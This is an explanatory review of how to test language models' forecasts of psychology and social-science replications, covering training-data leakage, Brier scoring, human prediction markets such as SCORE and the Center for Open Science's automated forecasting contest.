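# Testing language models' scientific judgement on replications that have not yet been run

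## Why a replication that has not been run makes a clean test

Researchers now ask large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text, to predict the results of experiments. Some of these experiments are replications, which repeat a test of a published finding, in psychology for example, on new participants. Replications are slow and expensive, so a model that could predict their results well would help people decide which findings to recheck. Its predictions would also be some evidence of how well it can judge research. But the model's training data may already include the outcome.

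The Many Labs 2 project repeated 28 psychology studies, mostly with larger samples, and published its results in 2018. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 of those studies, nine that replicated and five that did not. Four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o) played the participants, producing 1,000 sets of answers for each experimental setup. The researchers then ran Many Labs 2's statistical tests on the simulated answers and counted a significant effect in the original direction as a prediction that the study replicates.

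Among runs with at least ten usable studies, Mistral 7B had the highest F1, 0.77 on 11 studies. F1 combines the share of "replicates" predictions that were right with the share of replicating studies that the model found. Answering "replicates" for all 11 studies would have scored slightly higher, at 0.78.

Even if the figure had been 0.95, it would still be hard to tell whether the models had used judgement or recalled the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff as October 2023, about five years after Many Labs 2 came out. The 14 studies include Joshua Knobe's finding that people call a side effect intentional more readily when it is harmful, which replicated. They also include Rottenstreich and Hsee's finding that people tend to prefer a film star's kiss to $50 when they are unlikely to get either,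 and there the replication found the opposite effect. A forecaster with good judgement would have to predict these outcomes from some difference between the two papers, while one who had read Many Labs 2 could give the right answers without the papers. Saynova and colleagues report no check that could distinguish judgement from recall.

The problem remains when models play participants instead of being asked whether a study replicates. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, points out that training text describes the classic experiments together with their expected results. Bose ran a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several confederates give the same wrong answer before the subject speaks. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented a routine task, but followed it 83.3% of the time when the prompt named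 the experiment. This doesn't prove recall, because two Llama models hardly reacted to the name, and the name may work simply as an instruction. Still, the result means that human-looking answers from a model are weak evidence about how people would behave.

### Replication, reproduction and success

The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) defines replication as investigating the same question with independent data. Reproduction repeats an analysis on the same data. Older usage mixes the two terms. For example, some of the Center's own "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data, which makes them replications.

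A replication produces a new number that is not in the original paper. In a reproduction, the number to match is the published one, which a model may remember from its training. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a check for this. The researchers gave a model only a paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. They flagged the study as potentially contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 of the published value in Cohen's d, a standardised measure of effect size.

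Whether a replication counts as a success depends partly on convention. The most common criterion requires a statistically significant effect (usually p < 0.05) with the same pattern as the original. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, use it as a main measure but note that it gives only a yes-or-no verdict and doesn't account for how precise the estimates are. They also applied twelve other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion, though some could be applied to only part of the sample. A forecaster therefore needs to know the criterion beforehand.

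A replication can fail even when the original claim is true. The new study can miss a real effect through sampling error, or differ from the original in some way that nobody thought important. A forecaster is therefore predicting the result of a particular future study, and has to consider its size and design.

### Four states of an outcome

A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. The date is approximate and can be too early or too late. The specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* list a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, both as January 2026, for a model released that June.

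Leakage occurs when a forecaster has information about an outcome that the test assumes it lacks. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes two routes. Information can arrive at forecast time, for instance when a search engine returns a page published after the supposed date of the forecast. It can also already be in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, in which case cleaning the test set cannot remove it. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives an economic example of the second route. A model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can use it to "predict" that inflation will rise, without inferring anything from the 2021 Federal Reserve statement it is given.

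How much leakage is possible depends on where the outcome stands when the model makes its forecast.

| State of the outcome at forecast time | What a model could have seen |
|---|---|
| Not yet generated | The original paper, the replication plan and other people's opinions, but no result |
| Generated but withheld | The same, plus whatever slipped out in a talk, a draft or a shared file |
| Published after the training cutoff | Nothing in training if the stated cutoff is right; the full result if the model can search the web |
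| Published before the training cutoff | The result itself, perhaps many times over |

The Many Labs 2 outcomes were public before GPT-4o's cutoff. *Nature* received Tyner and colleagues' manuscript on 3 March 2025 and published it on 1 April 2026, so the results were withheld for about thirteen months. They were published after Claude Fable 5's January 2026 cutoff, but a model trained on text up to the summer of 2026 could have read them. Whether an outcome counts as public, withheld or published after the cutoff therefore depends on the forecast it is paired with, and a test set that is sound for one model can be contaminated for a later one.

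A pending replication is one that researchers have planned and specified but not yet collected data for, so its outcome does not exist yet. The definition mentions data collection because some replications use existing data. Tyner and colleagues, for example, re-tested 164 papers, 66 of them with existing datasets that the original authors had not used. Before anyone analyses such a dataset, the answer is unknown but already fixed, and other papers on the same data may hint at it. This case is closer to a withheld outcome than to a pending one.

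A prospective forecast is one recorded before the outcome exists or before anyone knows it. Paleka and colleagues say the gold standard is to run a forecaster on unresolved questions and wait for the answers, but they note that the wait can last months or years. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which the tester already knows the outcomes and asks the model to forecast as of an earlier date. A common safeguard is a temporal holdout, a test set limited to outcomes that became known after the model's cutoff.

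Ignoring models' training cutoffs can change a test's conclusions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on 208 forecasting questions. Models with enough questions on both sides of their cutoffs were more accurate on those that had resolved before the cutoff, by 0.05 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap could be because the earlier questions were easier. But the ranking of the models also changed when the researchers kept only the 94 clean questions. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth, and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

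People may also have read the answer. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023), groups of researchers at a psychology conference judged 25 claims from past replication projects. Their pooled judgements were right for 84% of the claims, but the replication results were already public, and the organisers expected some participants to know some of them.

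### What judgement would mean here

Fraser and colleagues' procedure, repliCATS, is a reasonable example of the work a forecast should involve. Each participant reads the claim and the original paper, then estimates the probability that the claim will replicate, giving lower and upper bounds and reasons. The participants then see and question one another's reasoning, and each privately makes a second estimate. These estimates are averaged or combined with a more elaborate formula.

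Scientific judgement here means estimating from a study's design, evidence and context whether its claim will hold in new data. Design and evidence include the sample size, the measures and the strength of the statistical result. Context is broader and harder to define. Judgement includes knowing that small studies with surprising results often fail, which a model may well have learned from reading about failed replications, but knowing that this particular study failed is recall.

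Earlier replications of the same claim are legitimate evidence, and a human expert would use them too, but they make an item a poor test of whether the forecaster can judge a study. If a team planned a new replication of Knobe's study tomorrow, its outcome would not yet exist, but any model with access to the results of Many Labs 2 would have a strong hint. Claims that nobody has yet tried to replicate are therefore more informative. Published human forecasts pose a similar problem, since a model can copy them without weighing any evidence itself.

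### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score grades forecasts that come as probabilities. Write $x_i$ for the stated probability that claim $i$ replicates, and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score over $n$ claims is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect and lower is better. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, judge three claims, of which only the first replicates.

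| Claim | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Squared error | Ben's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mean | | | 0.163 | | 0.277 |

Both are on the right side of 0.5 for two of the three claims, so counting correct answers would give a tie. Ben's confidence on claim 2 makes his score worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 0.5 every time, whatever the outcomes.

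A single number mixes several things together. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, give an exact way to separate them:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Three claims are too few to show this, so this example uses 100 claims, of which 50 replicate. A forecaster gives 50 of the 100 claims a 0.8 probability of replicating and the other 50 a probability of 0.2. In the 0.8 group, 35 claims replicate (70%), and in the 0.2 group, 15 do (30%).

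- Miscalibration is the squared gap between what the forecaster said and how often claims in the group replicated. Here it is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, and the same for the other group.
- Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's replication rate and the overall rate, (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, again the same for both. It measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that do not, and it lowers the score.
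- Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, the share of claims in the set that replicate. Here it is 0.25.

The total is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22, which is also what the formula gives directly. (When forecasts take many different values, Dimitriadis and colleagues use an algorithm that pools neighbouring forecasts into groups automatically.)

The uncertainty term is the score of someone who knows the base rate $p$ and nothing else, and so says $p$ for every claim. A share $p$ of the claims replicate and cost $(1-p)^2$ each. The remaining share, $1-p$, fail and cost $p^2$ each. The average is

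$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Always forecasting the base rate $p$ gives an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which has its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and is nearly flat around it. Tyner and colleagues found that 49.3% of papers and 55.1% of individual claims replicated by the usual criterion, which gives scores of 0.250 and 0.247. An uninformed forecaster would therefore score about 0.25 whether it knew these base rates or always said 0.5. Knowing the base rate matters more when it is further from one half. At the 28.6% success rate of the strictest criterion, always stating the base rate would score 0.204, so a forecaster that scored 0.22 would have done worse. Brier scores from sets with different base rates, or different criteria for success, are not directly comparable.

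A forecaster can also discriminate fairly well and still score worse than the base rate. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, on a scale where lower is better. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.244, and the leading European ensemble forecast scored 0.266. The ensemble discriminated better than a forecast built from past climate records (0.044 against 0.032), but its miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed that advantage, and the climate-based forecast scored better overall, at 0.234.

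The split does not reveal leakage, however. If a model has memorised the outcomes of 20 of the 100 claims, ten successes and ten failures, it can give 1 or 0 for each of them. If it has no information about the other 80 and gives 0.5 for each, its score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, better than the 0.22 of the forecaster who sorted the claims by reading the papers. Its calibration is perfect, and the 20 memorised answers count as 0.05 of discrimination. If the 100 replications were still pending, the model would have no outcomes to memorise, and giving 0.5 throughout would score 0.25.

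## Human forecasts of planned replications

Researchers were forecasting the results of replications well before anyone asked language models to. Their record gives some idea of how predictable these results are, and it is the obvious baseline for a model. Many of the forecasts come from prediction markets, in which participants bet on the outcomes.

### How a replication market works

Suppose a team plans to replicate a study and will count a significant effect in the original direction as a success. The organisers of a prediction market create a contract that pays one token if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A trader who puts the chance of success at 70% expects to profit by buying it at 0.60 or selling it at 0.80. Either trade moves the price towards 0.70, so researchers usually read the final price as the group's probability of success. When the replication ends, the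 organisers pay the winners and can score the final price like any other forecast.

With dozens of contracts and only a few dozen traders, a buyer could wait a long time for a seller. Organisers therefore often use an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade at a price set by a formula. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used this one:

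$$p = \frac{e^{s/b}}{e^{s/b} + 1}$$

Here $s$ is the number of shares the program has sold, net of those it has bought back, and $b$ sets how hard the price is to move. The markets used $b = 100$. The price starts at 0.50, and buying 20 shares for about ten tokens moves it to 0.55. Each trader had 100 tokens, worth $50. A trader who spent them all on one study could push its price from 0.50 to about 0.82, but would have nothing left for the others.

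Before trading, participants usually give in a survey their own probability that each study will replicate. The average of these answers is a second, cheaper forecast.

### The early markets

Anna Dreber and colleagues published the first replication market in 2015. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) reports that it predicted 70% of the outcomes correctly, counting any price above 0.5 as a prediction of success. The next few markets predicted between 61% and 86% correctly. Each covered a small set of studies, so *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects, with 103 findings in total. The markets were right about 73% of these and the survey averages about 66%. Both overestimated the replication rate, the market prices by 14 percentage points.

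*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) uses those pooled results as a benchmark for its own markets. Students at the University of Hong Kong replicated 28 well-cited studies in social psychology and decision making. Traders could read the original articles, short summaries and the replications' preregistrations, which are public, time-stamped plans. Sixteen of the 28 studies replicated (57%), while the average market price implied a 70% chance of replication. The market predicted 18 outcomes correctly, only two more than predicting "replicates" every time would have. Its Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.245 for always forecasting the base rate.

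Some of these forecasts may not have come before the data. The first market ran from 10 to 23 December 2019 and covered 12 studies, and the second ran from 1 to 15 September 2020 and covered 16. Chandrashekar and colleagues describe the replications as planned at the start of the academic year, and they told traders how the studies would be run, but they give no dates for data collection in their main text. The first market is more doubtful because some of the students were on one-semester courses and could have had data by mid-December.

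Any existing results were probably not public. The organisers asked people who signed up whether they had inside information, and excluded one member of the replication team. First-round prices were almost unrelated to outcomes (a correlation of 0.08, against 0.56 in the second round), so they show no sign of a leak. With so few studies, though, the difference between the rounds could easily be due to chance.

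### A market that chose which studies to replicate

The order of events is much clearer in Holzmeister and colleagues' project, where 162 traders placed their bets before any of the replications began. The team selected 41 experiments published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2015 and 2018, all run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had preregistered a replication plan for each by the time the survey opened in October 2021. The market ran from 8 to 22 November 2021, and the replications ran from January 2022 to October 2023.

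Holzmeister and colleagues used market prices to choose which 26 of the 41 studies to replicate, a design called a decision market. They replicated the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. The traders knew this rule in advance.

| Final price | Studies | Replications run | Tokens per correct share | Average price | Successes |
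|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.87 | 10 |
| Middle 17 | 17 | 2 | 8.5 if run, 0 if not | about 0.57 | 0 |
| Lowest 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0.30 | 4 |

The random draw gave traders a reason to bet on studies in the middle. Without it, a bet on those studies could never have paid, and traders would have concentrated on the studies they expected to finish at the top or bottom. Each study in the middle had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, and a correct share paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens if the study was selected, so the expected payment for a correct share was one token, the same as for the other studies.

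Of the 26 studies, 14 replicated (54%). If we count the top group as predicted successes and the bottom group as predicted failures, the market's predictions were correct for 18 of 24 studies (75%). Its Brier score on all 26 was 0.188, compared with 0.202 for the survey average and 0.249 for always forecasting the base rate.

These figures somewhat overstate the forecasters' accuracy, because the rule mostly leaves out studies about which the market was unsure. When planning their project, Holzmeister and colleagues applied the same rule to random draws of 41 studies from the earlier markets and got a median correlation of 0.67 between prices and outcomes, compared with 0.58 in the full pooled data. The correlation in their own replications was 0.51, lower than either, but with 26 studies the estimate is very imprecise.

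The published averages imply that the market's Brier score was about 0.17 on the top and bottom groups. A well-calibrated forecast of 0.57 has an expected score of about 0.245. If the market had averaged that on the middle 17, its score for all 41 would have been roughly 0.20 instead of 0.188.

The 15 forecasts whose replications were never run cannot be scored. Prices and survey averages agreed closely across all 41 studies (a correlation of 0.90), but they came from the same people, so their agreement is weak evidence that either was right. The only direct evidence about the middle group comes from the two studies picked at random, which both failed to replicate even though their average price was about 0.63. Two random picks are enough to give people a reason to forecast honestly, but far too few to estimate the group's replication rate reliably. If each represents 8.5 studies, the estimated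 replication rate for the whole set is 14/41, or 34%. It would have been 55% if one of them had replicated and 76% if both had.

Those 15 studies still have public replication plans and recorded human forecasts. Unless someone has since run the replications, a model could be tested on them, although a recent model's training data may include the market's prices.

The traders all had a PhD or were studying for one, mainly in psychology or economics, but they rated their knowledge of the topics low, at 2.3 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Holzmeister and colleagues found no clear relation between the average expertise reported for a study and the accuracy of its forecast. In the survey, the traders also judged whether the Covid-19 pandemic had changed each study's chances of replicating, which had worried some of the original authors. Their answers had essentially no relation to the replication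 results.

### SCORE

The largest collection of human forecasts comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It started in 2019 to find quicker ways than replication to judge published claims. The organisers sampled 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. Two teams collected human forecasts for about 3,000 claims from these papers. repliCATS used the group discussions described earlier, and Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets. The Center for Open Science coordinated replications of a much smaller number of these claims.

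Replication Markets handled about 300 claims a month for ten months, according to Gordon, who worked on it. Each month had a week of surveys followed by two weeks of trading. The team expected about 100 of the 3,000 claims to get a direct replication but didn't know which ones, and shares in the rest would pay nothing. Because the project didn't scale payments as Holzmeister and colleagues did, traders who could guess which studies were easy to repeat had a reason to concentrate on those.

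The team set each market's starting price as a forecast based on the p-value of the original result, so even a claim that nobody traded would have had an informative price. A p-value roughly measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, and results with lower p-values had replicated more often in earlier projects. Each market opened at 0.8 if the original p-value was at most 0.001, at 0.4 if it was between 0.001 and 0.01, and at 0.3 if it was higher.

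The team used a method called surrogate scoring to reward survey answers without waiting years for outcomes. It replaces the missing outcome with a random stand-in based on the participants' average forecast, and corrects for the stand-in's expected errors. This can help identify good forecasters early, but only real replications can establish whether their forecasts were right.

### What the replications found

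The replications covered 274 claims from 164 papers. The sample was random at first, but stopped being random when the organisers had to find teams with the right skills and resources for each study. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of those with completed replications. The forecasts were therefore tested on claims that were feasible to replicate, which may be easier or harder to predict than other claims.

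The two success rates given earlier, 49% by paper and 55% by claim, differ only in how they count papers with several claims. If two of a paper's three claims replicate, the paper counts as two successes in three claims for the rate by claim, but as two-thirds of a success in one paper for the rate by paper. The rate by claim is higher because papers with more tested claims tended to have a larger share of them replicate. A forecaster should start from 55% when asked about individual claims, and nearer 49% when asked about a single claim from each paper.

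In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues also report smaller effects in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so this share fell from about 6% to 1%. Some decline was to be expected, because the researchers chose only positive results to replicate, and these tend to include overestimates due to chance.

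The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. A forecaster who assumed the published effects were accurate would therefore have predicted success for almost every study and been wrong about half the time. Much of the skill in forecasting these studies must be in judging which effects are exaggerated, and by how much.

### When the forecasts were made

Replication Markets collected forecasts between 12 August 2019 and 28 September 2020. The pandemic delayed the replications, and in 2021 Gordon wrote that no results were available yet and that the replications were due to be finished in 2022. Most of the forecasts therefore probably predate the outcomes. Some may not, because Tyner and colleagues list ethics approvals whose numbers appear to date from July and September 2019, so some teams were already preparing when the forecasting began. Confirming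 this would require dates for each claim.

It is less clear whether the repliCATS forecasts came before the replications. Its dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, covers 4,000 claims and dates the programme to 2019–2022, which overlaps with the period of the replications. Another complication for both teams is that some replications used existing data. Only 98 of the 164 papers had replications that needed new data, and these come closer to a test on pending replications.

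### How accurate the forecasts were

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, using the best-performing metric for each. The underlying study, Mody and colleagues' *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (2026), reports medians and ranges:

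| Team | Median accuracy | Range | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 73% | 68–76% | 0.76 |
| repliCATS | 68% | 59–78% | 0.76 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed, so random guessing gives 0.5. The upper ends of the two teams' accuracy ranges are 76% and 78%. The press release has these figures the other way round, probably by mistake.

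Mody and colleagues' figures are based on replications of 37 claims. The New York Times (2026) also reports that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time, but puts the number of replications at 132. In a set of 37, each claim accounts for 2.7 percentage points, and the difference between repliCATS's median of 68% and its best result of 78% is four claims. The standard error of a 73% success rate is about 7 points, so these data cannot show which team was better.

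Reporting the best metric makes this worse. The repliCATS team had 38 ways of combining its participants' judgements, and Replication Markets planned to submit ten sets of scores. If ten methods were each right 68% of the time in the long run and made independent errors, the best of them would score close to 80% on average on 37 claims, by luck. The real methods used many of the same judgements, so their errors overlapped and the effect of luck was presumably smaller. But luck is still likely to explain some of the gap between the medians and the best results, and someone choosing a method before the outcomes were known couldn't have counted on choosing the best one, so the medians are a fairer guide to what people can do.

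They are also well below the 84% that repliCATS groups achieved on claims whose outcomes were already public. Leakage could explain the gap, but the two sets contain different claims and both are small.

### A yardstick for models

On this record, a model that predicted about 70% of pending replications correctly would do about as well as groups of researchers. The two markets with published Brier scores had 0.19 and 0.22, modestly better than the score of about 0.25 that always stating the base rate would have earned on either set. Survey averages, the most natural comparison for a model that just states probabilities, were only slightly worse than the market prices, at 0.20 and 0.24.

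The original p-value also helps predict replication, and it takes less effort to obtain than human forecasts. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that in the pooled early projects, 74% of findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those above it. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, an extension of SCORE, compared the two kinds of forecast. The starting market prices, based only on p-values, were right 76% of the time, while the final prices after trading were right 69% of the time.

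People may do much worse without an original p-value. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* covers 22 new hypotheses, which had no original results to consult, and reports little evidence that the 39 participants could predict the outcomes. The small sample and the less familiar statistics used to test the hypotheses may also have contributed. A model that matched the human forecasters on replications might be relying on little more than the p-value, so a test should also score predictions made from the p-value alone on the same claims.

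## The Center for Open Science's contest for automated forecasts

SCORE's human forecasts took months of surveys, trading and discussion, so DARPA also funded three teams to build software that could assess claims much faster. The Center for Open Science later ran a public contest, the Predicting Replicability Challenge, on the same problem. Most of the replications in these tests already had results that SCORE had not yet published. The contest's last round may also have included some pending replications.

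### SCORE's three automated systems

Synthetic Markets, built at Pennsylvania State University, replaced the human traders in a prediction market with bots. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version. Software reduced each paper to 41 features, such as p-values, sample size, number of authors and citation counts. The bots then bought contracts on whether a replication would succeed, and the closing price served as the forecast.

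Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, explain how the bots decided what to buy. Each bot represented one paper with a known replication result. If that paper had replicated, the bot bought only "will replicate" contracts, and otherwise it bought only the opposite. It traded when the new paper's features were close enough to those of its own paper, with the required closeness depending partly on the current price. During training, an evolutionary algorithm kept the profitable bots and added slightly altered copies of them.

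When no bot was close enough to trade, the market gave no forecast. In a test on 192 papers with known outcomes, it gave forecasts for only 68 and was right on 89% of those. If it had guessed at random on the other 124, its overall accuracy would have been about 64%. The bots couldn't read about the replications, but the citation counts might have contained some information about the results, since a well-known failure can change how often people cite the original paper.

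A+, from TwoSix Technologies, worked from the text of the paper. *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an early pipeline from the same company. The pipeline labelled each paragraph as methods, results and so on, then extracted details such as the sample size, the participants' pay and the number of people excluded. It also rated the writing for readability, subjectivity and sentiment. The best program for extracting details had an F1 of 0.70 on examples it had not trained on, so forecasts would sometimes have relied on wrong or missing facts.

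The third system, MACROSCORE, came from the University of Southern California. Its paper, *Scoring Scientific Research*, outlines a plan to combine features of the text with a map of the surrounding field. The map would include a database of linked claims and networks of citations and co-authors.

According to the Center for Open Science, none of the three systems was consistently effective at predicting which claims would replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' scores were modestly calibrated to the distribution of human judgements but did not distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't.

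One likely reason is that the teams designed the systems to predict what experts would say. SCORE had human judgements on thousands of claims but few replication results, so predicting the judgements gave the teams far more data to train on. But software can match the distribution of experts' scores without matching their ranking. If experts give high scores to 30% of claims, a program that gives high scores to a different 30% matches the distribution but captures none of the experts' information about individual claims. Even a perfect copy would have repeated the experts' mistakes, and they were right only about 70% of the time.

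The choice of features may also have mattered. The early version of Synthetic Markets used only features of whole papers, so it would have given the same score to every claim in a paper, even if some replicated and others didn't.

### Adding people to the bots' market

In April 2023 the Penn State team let researchers trade alongside the bots. The team had trained the bots on 402 replication results, including 89 from SCORE. The test used another 30 SCORE results, five from each of six fields. These were unpublished, so participants could not look them up. The 97 participants received the papers and claims two days ahead, and each market ran for 12 hours. For the 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology, the team also ran markets without bots.

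Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the hybrid markets "consistently matched or outperformed" those with only bots or only people. The final prices they publish don't support this. Of the 30 claims, 17 replicated, and the prices give these scores:

| Forecast | Claims | Correct | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 30 | 17 | 0.249 | 0.62 |
| Bots and people | 30 | 16 | 0.246 | 0.65 |
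| Always the base rate | 30 | 17 | 0.246 | 0.50 |
| People only | 15 | 9 | 0.244 | 0.66 |

On the 15 claims that all three kinds of market covered, the people-only markets had the best Brier score, 0.244, compared with 0.258 for the hybrid markets and 0.262 for the bot-only markets. Forecasting the base rate for every claim would have scored 0.249. These differences are too small to mean much with so few claims.

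A review on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, points out that the bots predicted success for all 30 claims. Their prices ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76. Their AUC was still above 0.5, at 0.62, because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Pairing each of the 17 claims that replicated with each of the 13 that didn't gives 221 pairs, and AUC is the share of these in which the claim that replicated had the higher price. That was true of 136 pairs, counting a tie as half.

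Lowering every price by 0.15 would leave the AUC at 0.62, though it would alter the Brier score and switch many predictions from success to failure. AUC can therefore show that a forecaster has some ability to rank claims even if its probabilities are poor. But the standard error of an AUC on 30 claims like these is about 0.10, so 0.62 could easily be luck.

### How the contest worked

In 2025, the Center for Open Science opened the Predicting Replicability Challenge to any automated method, with cash prizes for the top three teams in each round. According to the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* page, the organisers selected an initial 300 effects for the training data from a database of more than 3,000 replication effects.

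For each test claim, the teams received the claim's text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) includes as an example the finding that people feel more pressed for time when they see more conflict between their goals, with a p-value of 0.006. Teams could also use the full papers. They returned a score from 0 to 1 for each claim. They could submit up to three sets of scores per round, and only the best set counted.

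| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned deadline for forecasts | 31 October 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams better than 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | – | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom fifth of forecasts | – | 33% | 29% |
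| Gap between top and bottom fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The last four rows use each team's best set of scores, which flatters the teams a little.

### Round 1: worse than saying 0.5

All ten teams did worse than a forecaster who gave every claim a 0.5 probability of replicating, but better than random scores between 0 and 1. The Center for Open Science found that claims replicated about half the time, whatever probability the teams had given them.

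Forecasts like these score worse than 0.25 because confidence costs points when it carries no information. If half the claims replicate and a forecast $x$ is unrelated to the outcome $y$, the expected Brier score is

$$E[(x-y)^2] = 0.25 + E[(x-0.5)^2]$$

The second term is the average squared distance of the forecasts from 0.5. It is zero for a team that always forecasts 0.5. For random forecasts it is 1/12, which gives a total of about 0.33. A team with no information could therefore have improved its score just by moving its forecasts towards 0.5.

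The replications in this round had already been run, but their outcomes were withheld. They came from SCORE, whose replication paper had been submitted to *Nature* but was not published until April 2026. A language model trained before then could not have read the published results, but many people knew some of them. The paper has 292 authors, and Chakravorti and colleagues had already used 119 SCORE outcomes in 2023. A leak to the teams was therefore possible, but the scores show no sign of one. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports a median AUC of 0.53, and a team that knew many of the outcomes would have scored much higher.

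### Round 2: training on the earlier outcomes

Before the second round, the Center gave the teams the outcomes of the 132 round 1 claims. The 130 new claims also came from SCORE, and their outcomes were still unpublished at the January deadline. This time every team's best set of scores beat 0.25. The median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, and the median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

Better calibration alone could not have produced this. Moving all the forecasts towards 0.5 would have improved the Brier scores without changing the order of the forecasts or the AUC. The teams must have ranked the claims better, and the replication rates differed greatly between the top and bottom fifths.

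The round 1 outcomes may explain the improvement, because they gave the teams 132 training examples from the same programme as the test. The earlier training data came from other replication projects. Experience of the contest can't explain the whole improvement, because the Center for Open Science reports that seven of the 15 teams were new, and they also beat 0.25 at their first attempt, which none of the ten teams in round 1 had managed.

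Always forecasting round 1's replication rate of 52% would have scored about 0.248 in round 2, barely better than always forecasting 50%. If round 1's outcomes helped, it was mainly by showing which features of a claim went with successful replication.

But the claims were also different, and teams had time to improve their methods or switch to newer models. To measure the effect of the training data, the teams would have to run their round 1 methods unchanged on the round 2 claims, then retrain them on the round 1 outcomes and run them again. The Center's reports on the contest include no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new data.

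Some of the gain might also have come from overlap between the rounds. The first two rounds used 262 claims, nearly as many as the 274 that SCORE replicated, and those 274 came from only 164 papers. The Center does not say whether it kept all the claims from a paper in the same round. If it didn't, a team could have used one claim's outcome to help predict the outcome of another claim from the same paper. The contest would still have been fair, since every team had the same data, but the scores would overstate how well these methods would do on papers with no known outcomes.

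### How good the round 2 forecasts were

According to the preprint, the top models matched or beat earlier efforts to predict these claims, depending on the comparison. The typical entry was probably weaker than SCORE's human forecasters, whose median AUC was 0.76, but that figure comes from only 37 claims, so the gap is uncertain.

The Center wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a viable way to evaluate research. Suppose that half the claims replicate, and that the forecasts, expressed as log-odds, follow bell curves of equal width for the claims that replicate and those that don't. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an AUC of 0.66 would then score about 0.23. Reaching 0.20 would take an AUC of about 0.76, the level the human forecasters reached. To reach 0.20, most teams would therefore have needed to rank claims better, however well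 they adjusted their probabilities.

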